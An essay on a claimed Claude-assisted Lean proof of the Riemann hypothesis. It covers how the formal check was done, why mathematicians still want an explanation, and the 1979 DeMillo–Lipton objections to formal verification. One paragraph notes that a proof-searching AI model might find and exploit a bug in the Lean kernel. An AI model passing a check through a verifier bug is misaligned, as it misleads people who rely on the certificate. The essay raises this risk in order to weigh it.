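Levent Alpöge released no prose version of his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, so there is no published prose for the formal proof to mismatch. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line. Alpöge published the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that Alpöge explained the lack of a prose version by saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

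Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) documents a check, completed on 21 November, that addresses all four.

| Question | How the check addressed it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The five main theorems are set out with an explanation of their meaning |
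| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 files compiled |
| Does it prove the stated theorem? | The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | A second, independently written kernel also accepted the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems use |

The Lean community certified the proof on the same day, so mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis is true and could treat as proved the many theorems that assume it.

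Understanding why the result is true will take much longer. Rubinstein used AI models to write a 265-page draft guide in the style of ordinary number theory. As of 22 November, the guide reduced the proof's central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proved none of them outright. Someone who wants to adapt the proof's ideas to another problem needs to understand why the proof works, and the kernel's check doesn't explain that.

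On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page prose proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours. Confirming that a proof of that length was correct would have taken far longer.

Some mathematicians and philosophers think a formal certificate isn't enough. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people reasons they can understand and share, so that they don't have to take a theorem on trust. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes theorems verified in Lean, but that doing so is basically an appeal to authority.

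These are good reasons to want an explanation, but they cast little doubt on the theorem. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat Rubinstein's checks, while few mathematicians read the whole classification of finite simple groups before relying on it. Accepting the result still requires trusting the software, but other people can test that software.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving computer programs correct. One of their objections was that people's requirements for a program are informal, while a proof concerns a formal specification, and no formal proof can show that the two match. The same problem applies to theorems, as the 11 mistakes in the reviewed *Annals* statements illustrate.

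The best reply is that a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines and some standard definitions that many people have already examined. A program's specification, by contrast, can be nearly as complicated as the program, so checking the specification instead may save little work. Misstated questions are also a problem for prose proofs. Paul Erdős misstated one of his own questions, and Aletheia solved it as written. The reply is weaker in fields such as symplectic geometry, where Lean's library lacks basic definitions and a translator would have to write many new ones.

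Their other objection was a regress. A program that checks proofs might be wrong, so somebody has to check the checker, and then whatever they used to check it. In practice, each stage can be much easier than the one before. The kernel is tiny compared with 17 million lines of proof, and people who examine it once can rely on it for every later theorem. If other programmers write a second kernel, the two are unlikely to share a bug.

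That doesn't remove all risk, because both kernels implement the same logic and could share a mistake. A model that searches for anything the kernel will accept might also find a bug that human users never triggered, so Buzzard's last question matters more for AI-written proofs. Still, two kernels that apply the same explicit rules are much easier to examine than two language models that may miss the same errors for unknown reasons.

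The replies don't address DeMillo and Lipton's broader concern about mathematicians' limited attention. OpenAI partly conceded the point when it released the local smoothing proof. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers to understand the new results, including those that Lean had already checked.
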